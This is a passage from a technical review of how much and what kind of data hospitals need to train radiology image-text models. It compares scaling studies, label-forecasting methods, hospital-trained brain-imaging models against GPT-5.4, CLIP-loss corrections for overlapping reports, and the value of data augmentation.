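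*RADAR*'s developers had 26 times as many CT examinations as Merlin's. Zhejiang University's trial registration, *Rapid Abdominal Diagnosis With AI & Radiology (RADAR)*, describes an observational study with Alibaba's research academy, using data from several inpatient centres. According to *RADAR*, the model learned from reports without manual labels and covers 146 findings in 18 anatomical structures, compared with Merlin's 30 zero-shot findings. In a reader study, the model's assistance raised the sensitivity of 26 radiologists by about 10%. That alone doesn't establish a benefit, because readers who flag more scans usually raise more false alarms too.

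Merlin and RADAR differ in training method, patients and tests as well as dataset size, so their results shouldn't be treated as two points on one learning curve. The RADAR team has also released a version trained from scratch on Merlin's scans. Testing that version and the full model on the same patients would show much more clearly what the other 385,000 examinations add.

### More images or more kinds of images

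A larger archive may add more images of the same kinds or images of new kinds. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BioVFM-21M*, tried to separate these two effects. They assembled 21 million images from more than 43 public sources, covering ten types of imaging from X-rays to microscopy. Using the images alone and a method like RAD-DINO's, they trained the same 303-million-parameter network separately on the full collection, on a random 200,000 images of all ten types, and on 400,000 ultrasound images. They then fitted linear probes for 12 small diagnostic tasks whose source datasets they had kept out of pretraining.

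Increasing the number of mixed images from 200,000 to 21 million improved the average AUROC by only 0.2%, while using all ten image types instead of ultrasound alone improved it by 0.97%. The mixed set also scored higher on the ultrasound task than the ultrasound-only set (92.75% against 91.87%), although it had half as many images and only some were ultrasound.

This suggests that a hospital should include data from all its departments before it tries to increase the total amount. But the result probably understates the value of adding more patients. The collection contains many three-dimensional scans, which Liu and colleagues cut into slices in three directions. A random 1% of slices can still include a few from most scans, so the small set may have covered nearly as many patients as the large one. The 12 tasks also left little room for improvement. A network trained only on everyday photographs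 already averaged 92.3%, and the team's final, larger model reached 94.4%.

The benefit of a larger network also varied by task. Increasing the network from about 5 million to 303 million parameters raised AUROC by 4.65% on a chest X-ray task, but on a retina task the gains stopped at about 22 million. The slopes of the fitted curves differed more than 40-fold across the 12 tasks, so a hospital can't infer its own learning curve from another group's average.

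### How many labelled cases a disease needs

Instead, a hospital could label a few cases, fit a curve and calculate how many more it needs. In *How Many Samples to Label for an Application Given a Foundation Model?*, Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on 21 findings in MIMIC-CXR. They kept four image encoders fixed and trained a simple classifier for each finding on 5 to 1,000 positive cases, with five negative cases for each positive one. They repeated each run ten times with different random samples. Then they fitted the power law with a ceiling to the results from runs with at most 50 positive cases and calculated where it would reach an AUROC of 0.90.

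The answers to how much data is needed ranged from 8 cases to more than a million, partly because the encoders differed. ResNet-50 is an older network trained on everyday photographs, while XraySigLIP was trained on about a million chest X-ray image-text pairs with a variant of CLIP's method.

| Finding | Cases forecast for 0.90, ResNet-50 | Cases forecast for 0.90, XraySigLIP | AUROC measured with all cases, XraySigLIP |
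|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary fibrosis | 2,545 | 8 | 0.99 |
| Aortic dissection | Over 1 million | 18 | 0.98 |
| Atelectasis | Over 1 million | 67 | 0.81 |
| Rib fracture | Over 1 million | 92 | 0.87 |
| Enlarged heart | Over 1 million | 2,365 | 0.86 |
| Collarbone fracture | Over 1 million | Over 1 million | 0.73 |

The counts include only positive cases, so 8 cases of fibrosis correspond to 48 labelled studies. They also don't measure how many patients a hospital must search to find those cases. In the earlier example, an archive of 200,000 X-rays yielded 46 training cases of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. With 46 cases and the best encoder, only 6 of the 21 findings are forecast to reach the target accuracy.

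The last column of the table shows that the forecasts can be too optimistic. For atelectasis, the curve predicted an AUROC of 0.90 after 67 cases, but the classifier reached only 0.81 with all the available cases. A shortage of cases can't explain the gap, because atelectasis appears on 14% of the Mayo X-rays. XraySigLIP was forecast to reach 0.90 with fewer than 100 cases for 13 findings, but for 3 of them the measured AUROC never reached that level.

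Extrapolating from 50 cases makes such errors likely, because a small mistake about the ceiling greatly changes the number of cases needed. On the curve at the start of this section, with a ceiling of 0.95, the model needs 400 examples to reach 0.90. If the ceiling is really 0.93, it needs about 1,100, and if it is 0.91, it needs 10,000. With a ceiling of 0.90, it never reaches 0.90. It is hard to distinguish between these ceilings with only 50 cases. Nechaev and colleagues report that the average error in predicting the final AUROC falls quickly up to 50 to 100 cases, but a small error in AUROC can still mean a tenfold error in the number of cases.

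The fitting procedure is also a problem because it doesn't allow an AUROC ceiling below 0.8. For collarbone fractures, ResNet-50 reached an AUROC of 0.56 with all the data, but the fitted curve still had to level off at 0.8 or higher. In such a case, a hospital should read a forecast of "over 1 million" as a sign that this encoder probably won't work, rather than as an estimate of how many cases to label.

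The low forecasts may also be too optimistic because some encoders may have seen the test data in training. XraySigLIP and the related XrayCLIP had trained on X-rays with text. If that training included the MIMIC-CXR test images, the encoders had already learned from text stating the answers, because the disease labels came from the MIMIC-CXR reports. The paper argues that the comparison is unbiased because none of the encoders had trained on the structured labels, but it does not rule out training on the test images or their reports. It also describes duplicating negative cases where there were too few, before dividing the data into training and test sets, which could have put copies of the same study in both.

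It is still plausible that an encoder trained on X-rays and their text needs far fewer labels than one trained only on photographs, and other work supports this. *Pillar-0* (2025), which presents a radiology model from Berkeley and San Francisco, reports an AUROC above 0.95 for brain haemorrhage with a twentieth of the data that the next most efficient model needed.

Training with text also seems to matter most when there are few labels. RAD-DINO, which was trained without text, did much worse than XraySigLIP on most findings in the labelling study. In the Mayo study, which had about 1.5 million labelled images for training the classifiers, the downloaded RAD-DINO was only 0.7 points behind MedImageInsight. The two studies used different versions of RAD-DINO and different classifiers, so this is only weak evidence.

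### Whether web data alone are enough

A hospital might avoid all this by using a general-purpose model that a company has trained on web data, but the older contrastive encoders work badly for CT. Blankemeier and colleagues applied OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, to the slices of their test scans and measured an F1 of 0.276. BiomedCLIP, which was trained on figures from medical articles, scored only slightly higher, at 0.285. Today's general models are far more capable, so judging whether they work for CT requires newer evidence.

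Most of the evidence comes from brain imaging at the University of Michigan, where a group trained NeuroVFM on 566,915 MRI and CT studies from two decades of routine care. Its image encoder learns without reports or labels, by predicting an embedding of the hidden parts of a scan from the visible parts. The preprint *Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models* (2025) presents this as a general way for hospitals to build models from their own archives.

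*Nature Medicine* published the study in 2026. According to AZoLifeSciences' *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (2026), the researchers connected the encoder to an open language model that wrote out the findings, then tested the system for a week on more than 1,100 new scans. It sorted urgent from non-urgent cases with 92.6% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for a system based on GPT-5. In a separate comparison on 300 imaging studies, clinicians preferred its reports more than twice as often as GPT-5's. But the system missed the critical finding in 21 of the 155 patients who had one, about one in seven, so it isn't safe to use alone.

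*A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the Michigan group, introduced Neuro-VL, a model trained on 911,506 studies from the same health system. Unlike NeuroVFM's, its image encoder learned contrastively from reports, using both whole summaries and single sentences. The comparison included Google's open model Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 (5 March 2026 version, medium reasoning effort), a newer version of the GPT-5 that OpenAI released in 2025. The test had 31,975 questions about where an abnormality was, what it looked like and what disease it indicated, using scans from Michigan and 24 public datasets.

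Neuro-VL beat GPT-5.4 in 16 of the 17 comparisons and scored 15.9 percentage points higher on average. It led Gemma 4 by 16.9 points. Its lead over GPT-5.4 was larger on children's scans, where it was right 89.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 61.8%. This fits the idea that private archives matter most where public examples are few. The gaps were smaller when the models compared two scans of the same patient. A version of Neuro-VL with extra training for this task correctly identified what had changed 87.5% of the time, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4.

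In the same results, Neuro-VL led NeuroVFM by 23.0 points, so GPT-5.4 averaged about seven points above NeuroVFM, although that hospital-trained model had beaten GPT-5. The comparison put NeuroVFM at a disadvantage because it can't answer questions. It wrote its findings, and GPT-5.4 then answered from that text, so anything NeuroVFM had not mentioned was lost. Even so, a hospital-trained model can evidently lose its advantage on some tasks quickly as general models improve.

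The test's design may also favour Neuro-VL. Its developers built the test, and GPT-5 models wrote both the training questions and many of the test questions from radiology reports, so the two sets were similar. Neuro-VL was also trained on examples that correct a user's false assumptions, which probably explains much of its advantage on misleading prompts. When the prompt named the wrong disease instead of the right one, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 99.6% to 44.5%, while Neuro-VL's fell only from 95.1% to 90.2%. A general model could be given the same sort of training without any hospital scans.

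Web training alone was therefore not enough for expert reading of brain scans, at least up to GPT-5.4. But Neuro-VL also relied on web training. Its language component is Qwen3-8B, a general model from Alibaba, and GPT-5 models turned the hospital's reports into its training questions. It also had far more hospital data than most institutions can supply. The full archive covers 440,236 patients, more than seven times as many as 200,000 X-rays would cover at the ratio of patients to X-rays in CheXpert Plus. Its success shows that nearly a million hospital studies, added to web-trained components, can beat a general model, but not whether 100,000 would be enough.

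## Why radiology reports teach a contrastive model less than web captions

A hospital with 100,000 image-report pairs has few pairs to train on, and under CLIP's loss a model also learns less from each one than from a web pair. Gao and colleagues, who trained on chest X-rays at Stanford, attribute this to how much radiology reports have in common. The sentence "no pleural effusion" is true of many patients, but the contrastive loss treats it as wrong for every patient in the batch except the one whose report it came from. Training therefore pushes the X-rays of other patients without an effusion away from a statement that is true of them.

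### Texts that are true of other patients

Gao and colleagues call a text compatible with an image if everything the text says is true of that image. They counted compatible texts in 1,000 random batches from MIMIC-CXR, using the reports to estimate what each X-ray showed. In a batch of 128, "no lung opacity" was true of 85 of the 127 other X-rays on average, "lung opacity" was true of 14, and "fracture" was true of 2. These proportions hardly change with batch size, so in a batch of 1,024, "no lung opacity" was true of 686 other X-rays on average.

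Web captions overlap far less than radiology reports do. CLIP's developers capped the number of pairs per search query, so even an image of the most common subject would share a batch of 32,768 with fewer than two others from the same query, on average. This comparison is rough because captions from different queries can also overlap, but the difference from radiology is still very large.

Full reports add a complication because each makes many statements. If four of a report's five statements are also true of another patient's X-ray, the loss still lowers that X-ray's score for the whole report, including the four true statements.

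### What the loss rewards

The effect is easiest to see before any training, in the earlier batch of four X-rays and their reports. Suppose the patient's own report and one other are both true of the first X-ray. Gao and colleagues split the change that CLIP's training makes to each report's score into a semantic part, which raises the score of every true report, and an identity part, which separates the patient's own report from the other true ones.

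| Report | Total push | Semantic part | Identity part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's own | +0.75 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| Another patient's, also true | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.50 |
| Another patient's, false (two of these) | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

For the other true report, the identity part is stronger than the semantic part, so training lowers the score of a correct description.

In general, let $m$ be the number of texts in the batch that are compatible with an image, including its own. CLIP's target $e$ is 1 for the image's own text and 0 for the rest. A target based on meaning, $q$, would be $1/m$ for each compatible text and 0 for the rest. If $p$ stands for the model's current probabilities, the push on the logits is

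$$e - p = \underbrace{(q - p)}_{\text{semantic}} + \underbrace{(e - q)}_{\text{identity}}.$$

The semantic part shrinks as the model learns and disappears once $p$ equals $q$. The identity part depends only on which texts are in the batch, so learning doesn't change it.

This limits how far the loss can fall when a model uses only clinical facts. Such a model must give all $m$ compatible texts the same score, so the image's own text can have a probability of at most $1/m$, and the loss can't go below $\ln m$. In the batch of four, that minimum is $\ln 2 = 0.69$. To get below it, the model has to tell apart texts that mean the same thing. It can do so by using features that don't help with diagnosis, such as a radiologist's favourite phrases or sentence order in the text, and a film marker or medical device in the image.

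### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues saw this when they trained with the standard loss on 60,000 pairs in batches of 128. With full reports, zero-shot AUROC on MIMIC-CXR rose to 0.661, then dropped to 0.601 by the end of training, while the training loss kept falling. AUROC dropped from 0.681 to 0.611 with only the impression, the radiologist's summary, and from 0.682 to 0.665 with one random sentence per report at each step.

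Ordinary overfitting doesn't seem to explain the late drop. A classifier trained on disease labels, with the same image encoder and the same X-rays, showed no such drop, and doubling the number of pairs didn't prevent it in the contrastive model. There is also direct evidence that the contrastive model had turned to irrelevant features. When it was asked to locate an enlarged heart, its strongest response fell inside the area marked by radiologists in 39% of cases at the peak, but in only 21% at the end, because the response had drifted towards markers and devices.

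A hospital can avoid the late drop by saving the model at its peak, if it has labelled images to find the peak with. This doesn't solve the whole problem, because the identity part is present from the first training step and probably lowers the peak too.

### Collapse with large batches

In the other, more abrupt failure, the standard method learned almost nothing with batches of 1,024. AUROC stayed near 0.5 and the loss stayed near $\ln 1{,}024$, its value for an untrained model. This is surprising because CLIP used batches 32 times as large.

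The same split of the gradient offers an explanation. At the start of training, the ratio of the identity part to the semantic part, both measured by squared length, is

$$\Gamma = \frac{B(m-1)}{B-m},$$

where $B$ is the batch size. The semantic share of the total is $1/(1+\Gamma)$. Suppose 30% of the other patients' texts are compatible with an image:

| | Batch of 128 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
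| Compatible texts from other patients | 38 | 307 |
| Loss of an untrained model, $\ln B$ | 4.85 | 6.93 |
| Loss floor, $\ln m$ | 3.66 | 5.73 |
| Semantic share of the initial gradient | 1.8% | 0.2% |

In both batches, learning the clinical facts can lower the loss by about 1.2, but the share of the gradient that teaches those facts is eight times smaller in the larger batch. The share also varies by finding. In a batch of 128, at the rates counted in MIMIC-CXR, it would be about 32% for "fracture" and 0.4% for "no lung opacity".

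Squared lengths exaggerate the imbalance. Measured by length, the semantic part is 13% of the gradient in the smaller batch and 5% in the larger one. The formula also describes only one image at a time. Across images, the identity pushes of different patients probably partly cancel in the shared encoder, while the semantic pushes for the same finding add up. So the formula explains why larger batches worsen the imbalance, but it can't predict the batch size at which training fails.

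### A test with coloured shapes

Radiology also differs from the web in its specialised language and subtle images, among other things. To rule out these differences as explanations, Gao and colleagues created CLEVR-Radiology, an artificial dataset that resembles radiology only in the overlap between its reports. Each of its 60,000 pictures shows two cubes, a sphere and a cylinder. The objects stand for the anatomy, and their colour, size and material stand for findings. For example, a grey, medium-sized rubber sphere is normal, while a red one has an "abnormality". Six of the twelve attributes are abnormal in 20% of pictures and six in 3%. A program writes the reports from templates, so the researchers know which texts are true of which pictures.

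Almost 95% of the report texts are unique, but they describe only 3,027 different combinations of attributes. Both failures appeared again. With batches of 256, accuracy peaked when the loss was near the floor the team had calculated from the templates, and then fell. With batches of 4,096, the model failed to learn.

This is strong evidence that overlapping reports are enough to cause both failures. It doesn't prove they are the only cause in real X-rays, where nobody can calculate the floor exactly because the true findings are unknown.

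### Correcting the target

If the target is the problem, replacing $e$ with an estimate of $q$ should help. The Stanford method, CorLIP, does this without changing the encoders. Before training, a program extracts the findings from each report. During training, every text that agrees with an image's findings receives a share of the target. A whole report's share depends on how many of its statements agree with those findings.

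The team tried two lists of findings. One contains the 13 findings that the program CheXbert recognises. The other contains 30 that the language model MedGemma extracted, distinguishing left from right. Either program can process 120,000 reports in under two hours on one graphics card.

The table gives the peak AUROC for training on single sentences in batches of 128. All four methods used the same encoders, images and training schedule and differ only in the target. MedCLIP, an earlier method, pairs images and texts from different patients according to their labels.

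| Target | MIMIC-CXR, 60,000 pairs | MIMIC-CXR, 120,000 pairs | CheXpert, 60,000 pairs | VinDr-CXR, 60,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 0.682 | 0.706 | 0.821 | 0.831 |
| MedCLIP | 0.774 | Not reported | 0.809 | 0.828 |
| CorLIP with CheXbert | 0.816 | 0.865 | 0.856 | 0.837 |
| CorLIP with MedGemma | 0.758 | Not reported | 0.866 | 0.873 |

On MIMIC-CXR, doubling the data raised the standard method's AUROC by 2.4 points and the CheXbert version's by 4.9. Correcting the target without adding data raised AUROC by 13.4 points, so a hospital would probably gain much more from a better target than from twice as much data.

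But this test favours the CheXbert version. Software extracts the MIMIC-CXR test labels from reports, using almost the same list of findings as the correction, so the model was trained on the distinctions that the test measures. On VinDr-CXR, which has 28 findings and comes from elsewhere, the CheXbert version's advantage over standard CLIP shrinks to 0.6 points. MedCLIP has a large lead on MIMIC-CXR but does slightly worse than standard CLIP on both outside collections.

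The MedGemma version better indicates what another hospital could expect. It gained 4.5 points on CheXpert and 4.2 on VinDr-CXR, still more than standard CLIP gained on MIMIC-CXR from twice the data. The claim that extra data help more once the target is right has less support, because the team tested it only with CheXbert and only on MIMIC-CXR. Each figure also comes from a single training run, and for MIMIC-CXR the team picked the peak on the test set. Chance could therefore easily explain a difference of 0.6 points, though it is unlikely to explain one of 13.

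The correction also made larger batches usable. With the MedGemma list and single sentences, AUROC rose from 0.711 at a batch size of 16 to 0.770 at 512, and was still 0.757 at 2,048. With full reports or impressions, training failed at 1,024 even with the corrected target. A single agreement score for a whole report doesn't identify which of its statements are true.

If the list of findings doesn't distinguish left from right, the target treats "left pleural effusion" and "right pleural effusion" as equally true of the same patient, so training does less to teach the model the difference. But a list with very fine distinctions leaves few compatible texts, which makes the target almost the same as CLIP's.

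### Splitting reports

Splitting reports into shorter texts can greatly improve results even without a corrected target. For Merlin, an abdominal CT model, Blankemeier and colleagues split each report by anatomy into short texts such as "liver: normal". Without the split, the average zero-shot F1 dropped from 0.741 to 0.656. They report the drop as 7.9 points, although the two averages differ by 8.5. No other training choice they compared in this test had as large an effect. Leaving out the 1.8 million diagnosis codes, for example, lowered the score by only 1.1 points. Both versions used the same scans, so the gain required no additional patients.

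Gao and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained on 25,528 CT scans from the Merlin project, keeping the encoders and training schedule fixed. Training on single sentences instead of full reports raised peak AUROC from 0.679 to 0.758, and correcting the target raised it to 0.793. On chest X-rays, switching to single sentences had raised the standard method's peak by only 2.1 points. CT reports are longer, which may be why splitting them helps more.

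Splitting reports probably helps partly because a short text isolates one fact, so the model doesn't have to match thirty sentences to different parts of the scan. The gain can't come from having fewer compatible texts, since splitting creates more of them. "Liver: normal" is true of far more patients than any complete report is.

Radiology reports are also much longer than the prompts a model is given in use. In *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding*, Wald, Hamamci and colleagues (2025) note that the findings section of a chest CT report in CT-RATE averages 243 tokens, while a zero-shot prompt has only a few words. A text encoder trained only on long reports has had little practice with short prompts. The team used a language model to shorten the sentences and sort them into eight sections, then shuffled the sentences during training so that the vision-language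 model could not rely on their order.

Wald and colleagues also added a second loss that resembles the diagnostic task. It trains the model to choose whether a statement or its negation, such as "pleural effusion" or "No pleural effusion", is true of an image. To create examples where the negation is right, the method takes an abnormal finding from a section of another patient's report, but only if the same section of the image's own report has no abnormal findings. The borrowed finding is therefore very likely untrue of the image, which avoids most of the false penalties in CLIP's loss. They report that the added loss improved results substantially.

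### Choosing unusual pairs

If many reports repeat the same facts, some pairs should be unnecessary for training. Wang and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with a model called CheXficient, using the 1.2 million chest X-ray pairs they had pooled at Stanford. During training, a selection program tracks a set of typical points in the embedding space. It selects more of the pairs far from these points and skips many of those close to them. It selected 280,000 pairs, 22.7% of the total.

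The team compared CheXficient with one model trained on all the pairs and another trained on 280,000 random pairs. All three had the same encoders and loss, and each made 20 passes over its data. In zero-shot classification on eight test collections, CheXficient did better than the full-data model on three and worse on one, with no significant difference on the other four. It used at most 27% of the computing time. CheXficient also did better than the random-selection model on all eight. For pneumothorax in one outside collection, its AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.831 for the random-selection model.

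CheXficient's selection contained fewer normal X-rays, more long reports, and more young children and patients over 65. Normal reports are the most likely to be true of other patients, so leaving many of them out means fewer reports in each batch also fit another patient's X-ray. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from reducing this overlap and how much from training on more examples of disease.

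The program could find 280,000 unusual pairs only because it had 1.2 million to choose from, so the result doesn't mean that a hospital needs only a quarter of the data it would otherwise need. A hospital's own 280,000 ordinary pairs would be more like the random selection, which did worse. Judging from the study, another 100,000 normal X-rays would probably add little. Selection also has limits with rare findings. CheXficient improved on the full-data model for 16 of 26 findings in VinDr-CXR, but showed no consistent gain for lung cysts and collarbone fractures, each present in under 0.1% of the training data.

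### Training on labels instead

All these remedies keep the contrastive loss. A more radical alternative is to extract disease labels from the reports and train an ordinary classifier on them. *A Reality Check of Vision-Language Pre-training in Radiology* (Silva-Rodríguez, Dolz and Ben Ayed, 2025) argues that researchers gave up this older approach too soon.

Two versions of a ResNet-50 image encoder were trained on the same 345,621 frontal chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. One learned from texts with CLIP's loss, and the other learned only from 14 labels that software had extracted from reports. Accuracy was averaged over the classes of each test. On findings covered by the labels, the label-trained model averaged 64.9% without further training and the CLIP-style model 58.6%. With a linear probe fitted on 16 images per class, the gap narrowed to 65.4% against 64.1%. On findings outside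 the labels, the probes were practically equal, at 35.3% and 35.4%.

The first gap is weak evidence about the images, because most of it comes from two test collections. On one, a pneumonia test, the label-trained model scored 94.6% and the CLIP-style model 63.0%. With a probe, the CLIP-style model reached 93.2% on the same test, so its image encoder had learned to recognise pneumonia, but the prompts had not elicited this ability. Without a probe, the CLIP-style model led on the other four collections, by margins that ranged from slight to clear.

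The comparison controls for the images and the encoder, but it isn't a clean test of reports against labels. More than half the images came from CheXpert, for which the team used template sentences generated from the labels instead of real reports. On those images, the CLIP-style model had no more information than the label-based model. Many of the images also shared the same template sentences, which causes the problem with CLIP's loss that Gao's team describes. The study therefore shows that labels do at least as well as the standard contrastive method on this mixed data, but not how they compare with real reports and a corrected target.

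The main argument for training on text is that it lets a model look for diseases nobody labelled. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues doubt that current models do this well. Earlier studies tested whether models could separate COVID-19 from normal X-rays using a description that mentions opacity and consolidation, both of which were already in the training data. A label-trained model can therefore do the same by averaging its learned weights for the two findings, and it scored 85.1% to the CLIP-style model's 74.2%. When the test had four possible answers and the prompt contained only the disease's name, the CLIP-style model scored 32.7%, compared with 25% for guessing.

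Labels used to be expensive, but language models have made them cheap. In *More performant and scalable*, Li, Lai and colleagues used three models, DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao, to label 18 abnormalities in about 50,000 chest CT reports from CT-RATE, at a cost of about $3. At that rate, a hospital could label 200,000 reports for roughly $12. The models found 91% to 96% of the abnormalities in CT-RATE's official labels, and 87% to 92% of the abnormalities they marked were in those labels.

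Those official labels came from another program, which its developers had checked against human annotations. The figures therefore measure agreement between two ways of reading reports, not agreement with a radiologist who looks at the scan. But the choice of labels hardly affected training. Encoders trained on the language models' labels reached an AUROC of 0.842 to 0.849, and the same encoder trained on the official labels reached 0.848. The comparison is well controlled because only the source of the labels varied.

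Li and colleagues then continued training the label-trained encoder with CLIP's loss on the full reports. The best version reached a zero-shot AUROC of 0.838 on CT-RATE and 0.773 on scans from another hospital, compared with 0.792 and 0.700 for the best earlier model. The rival models had different encoders and training methods, so the lead can't be attributed to labels alone. Label training followed by CLIP's loss, without further changes, scored 0.790, no better than the earlier model. The best version improved on that score through extra training on organ outlines, softened labels, and no longer rescaling the embeddings to length one.

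The paper also shows that contrastive loss was lower when training started from the label-trained encoder than from random weights or a video model. This alone is weak evidence of better diagnosis, because Gao's team found that the loss can keep falling while accuracy gets worse.

Gao and colleagues provide some counterevidence. Their corrected contrastive training on sentences did better on MIMIC-CXR than a label-trained classifier that used the same image encoder and X-rays. But the correction depends on extracted findings, so their method used both labels and text.

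The "reality check" also got its best results by combining labels and text, using one encoder with a separate output layer for each. With a linear probe, this encoder averaged 66.5% on the labelled findings and 36.5% on the others, both about one point higher than with labels alone. In the Mayo study, adding lists of tubes to the reports also improved some results.

The choice between labels and text therefore matters less than it may seem for a hospital that already has reports. Labels cost a few dollars to extract and are probably the better starting point for common findings that the hospital can name in advance. But the reports also contain findings that a short list of labels leaves out. PadChest's reports mention 174 findings, for example, while the classifier in the "reality check" learned 14. A language model could extract a much longer list for little more money, but many of the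 added findings would have only a few cases to learn from.

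## What data augmentation adds

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the data one already has. A hospital with 200,000 X-rays can tilt each one in ten slightly different ways and train on two million images without waiting for a single new patient. Developers of image-text models use four kinds of augmentation:

| What changes | Example | What the model learns to ignore |
|---|---|---|
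| The image | Cropping an X-ray, rotating it or changing its contrast | Position, tilt and exposure |
| The text | Picking one sentence, shuffling sentences or having a language model shorten the report | Wording, order and length |
| The pairing | Matching an X-ray with another patient's report of the same findings | Which patient a report came from |
| The whole example | Generating a synthetic X-ray from the words "left pleural effusion" | Whatever the generator varies from one image to the next |

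Training on single sentences, which helped so much with CT reports, is therefore a form of augmentation too.

Suppose a model trains on an X-ray with its report, and later on the same X-ray, tilted by five degrees, with the same report. The contrastive loss pulls both images towards the same text, so the encoder learns to ignore the tilt. The developer supplied this knowledge by deciding that tilt is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Without augmentation, the model would have to learn this from X-rays of many patients who happened to stand at different angles. But the tilted X-ray still shows the same patient, so tilting can't add diseases that are missing from the archive.

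### How many patients the copies are worth

Survey statisticians have a formula for samples in which some observations resemble each other, and it gives a rough idea of what copies are worth. Let $n$ be the number of patients, $k$ the number of copies per patient, and $r$ the correlation between two copies from the same patient. If a single image has variance $\sigma^2$ in whatever quantity is of interest, the average over one patient's copies has variance $\sigma^2(1+(k-1)r)/k$. Averaging over all patients divides this by $n$. The effective sample size is the number of independent images that would give an equally precise average:

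$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nk}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

With 200,000 patients, ten copies each and an assumed correlation of 0.95, the two million images are equivalent to about 209,000 independent ones. As $k$ grows, the effective sample size approaches $n/r$, so even a million copies per patient would be equivalent to fewer than 211,000. For the disease with 46 training cases in the earlier example, the limit is 48.

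Repeat X-rays of a patient add more information than altered copies of one X-ray because patients change between visits. If any two X-rays of the same patient had a correlation of 0.5, the 377,110 images in MIMIC-CXR, which come from 65,379 patients, would provide as much information as about 111,000 independent images.

The formula is a rule for averages, so it doesn't fully describe how augmentation affects training. If a network has wrongly learned to rely on brightness, a few copies with different brightness may correct this, even though they hardly raise the effective sample size. The formula also assumes that the copies are as realistic as the originals and that their labels are still true. It still shows that altered copies are far from the independent examples that statistical guarantees require.

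### Changes that make the report false

Mirroring is harmless for most photographs but not for chest X-rays. It moves the heart to the wrong side and turns a left pleural effusion into a right one, while the word "left" stays in the report. *MedCLIP* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless mirrored half of its training images at random. Its training targets came from 14 types of finding that don't record the side, so the mirroring didn't contradict the targets, but it gave the model little chance to learn left from right.

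In *Vision-Language Modelling for Radiological Imaging and Reports in the Low Data Regime*, Windsor, Jamaludin and colleagues (2023) mirrored X-rays and rotated them by up to 180 degrees while training the image encoder without text. Once they added reports, they stopped mirroring and limited rotation to 10 degrees. Their changes to the text were riskier, because one of them deleted each word with a probability of 10%, which turns "no pneumothorax" into "pneumothorax" about 9% of the time.

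Tight crops can remove the finding from the image. To train their classifiers, Nechaev and colleagues used mirroring, rotations of up to 90 degrees and square crops of 3% to 33% of the image. If those percentages refer to area, the smallest crop misses any given spot on the X-ray more than 95% of the time. A crop that small from an X-ray of a broken collarbone would usually not show the fracture, but it would still be labelled positive. This may be one reason why some of their classifiers levelled off at a low AUROC and some forecasts exceeded a million cases. They did not report results without the crops, so the size of the effect is unknown.

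In *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision*, Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues (2024) adapted a method designed for everyday photographs to train RAD-DINO, the image-only encoder in the Mayo study. They used larger crops and less severe blurring because findings depend on texture and context. From an X-ray 518 pixels wide, they cut large views 259 to 518 pixels wide, which contain at least a quarter of the image, and small views 104 to 259 pixels wide. Their ablations (experiments that change one part of a method at a time) didn't test these settings, but they support the reasoning about blur. At lower resolution, the encoder became worse at detecting pneumothorax and chest tubes, but only slightly worse at detecting large findings such as an enlarged heart.

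Moderate cropping can still help. Wald and colleagues trained a chest CT model on cubes cut from each scan, although the reports describe the whole scan. Shrinking the cubes from 38 cm to 26 cm wide slightly raised the AUROC of a classifier on the fixed encoder, from 0.831 to 0.838. They suggest a smaller view forces the encoder to learn several signs of disease instead of relying on the most obvious one. But zero-shot AUROC with short prompts fell from 0.669 to 0.631, and they settled on 32 cm.

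### What altered images and reports gained

Windsor and colleagues measured how well a model can learn from very few image-report pairs. They trained on 1,448 to 144,781 X-rays with reports from MIMIC-CXR and tested a linear probe on 12 conditions. The table compares an ordinary model that started from CLIP's weights with one that combined all their improvements. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, so guessing scores 50%.

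| Training pairs | Started from CLIP | All improvements combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1,448 | 67.4% | 68.9% |
| 7,239 | 69.5% | 71.2% |
| 14,478 | 69.9% | 71.9% |
| 28,956 | 70.8% | 72.8% |
| 72,390 | 71.9% | 73.7% |
| 144,781 | 72.6% | 74.5% |

The abstract describes the improvement in retrieval, which means finding the X-ray that belongs to a report, as roughly equivalent to ten times the data. For diagnosis, the gain was closer to fivefold. With 14,478 pairs, for example, the combined method matched the ordinary one with 72,390. (The paper's summary gives 70.1% for the smallest set, which would support a tenfold gain, but its results for the 12 separate conditions average 68.9%.)

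Augmentation accounts for only part of this. The combined method turned each image-text pair into six by using a cropped copy of the image, an edited copy of the report and the most similar report from another patient. It also compared individual words with regions of the image. Most importantly, the image encoder had already been trained on about 144,000 X-rays, and the text encoder separately on their reports, so the model with 1,448 pairs had been trained on about a hundred times as many images. A hospital that has only 1,448 X-rays can't expect the same result.

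Wald and colleagues separate the effects better in their CT experiments, because they changed one setting at a time on the same scans. They also varied how often training used reports shortened by a language model.

| Training data | Correct report among the top ten | Probe AUROC | Zero-shot AUROC, short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reports, mild changes to image position and shape | 31.7% | 0.831 | 0.669 |
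| Same, with shuffled sentences | 37.9% | 0.839 | 0.692 |
| Shuffled, with short reports 10% of the time | 39.3% | 0.838 | 0.712 |
| Shuffled, with short reports 75% of the time | 34.4% | 0.840 | 0.682 |
| Original reports, strong changes to images | 23.7% | 0.831 | 0.596 |

Rewriting the text clearly helped the model match scans with reports and respond to short prompts. It hardly changed the probe results, so the image encoder learned little more about disease. Strong image changes made matching worse but didn't affect the probe results. The developers call zero-shot classification with short prompts their noisiest measure, so the differences between results for different shares of short reports may be due to chance.

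New wording doesn't help by itself. CT-RATE's reports are translations from Turkish, and replacing them with a newer translation by GPT-4o lowered the share of correct reports among the top ten to 29.4%. Shortening the training text probably helped by making it more like the prompts.

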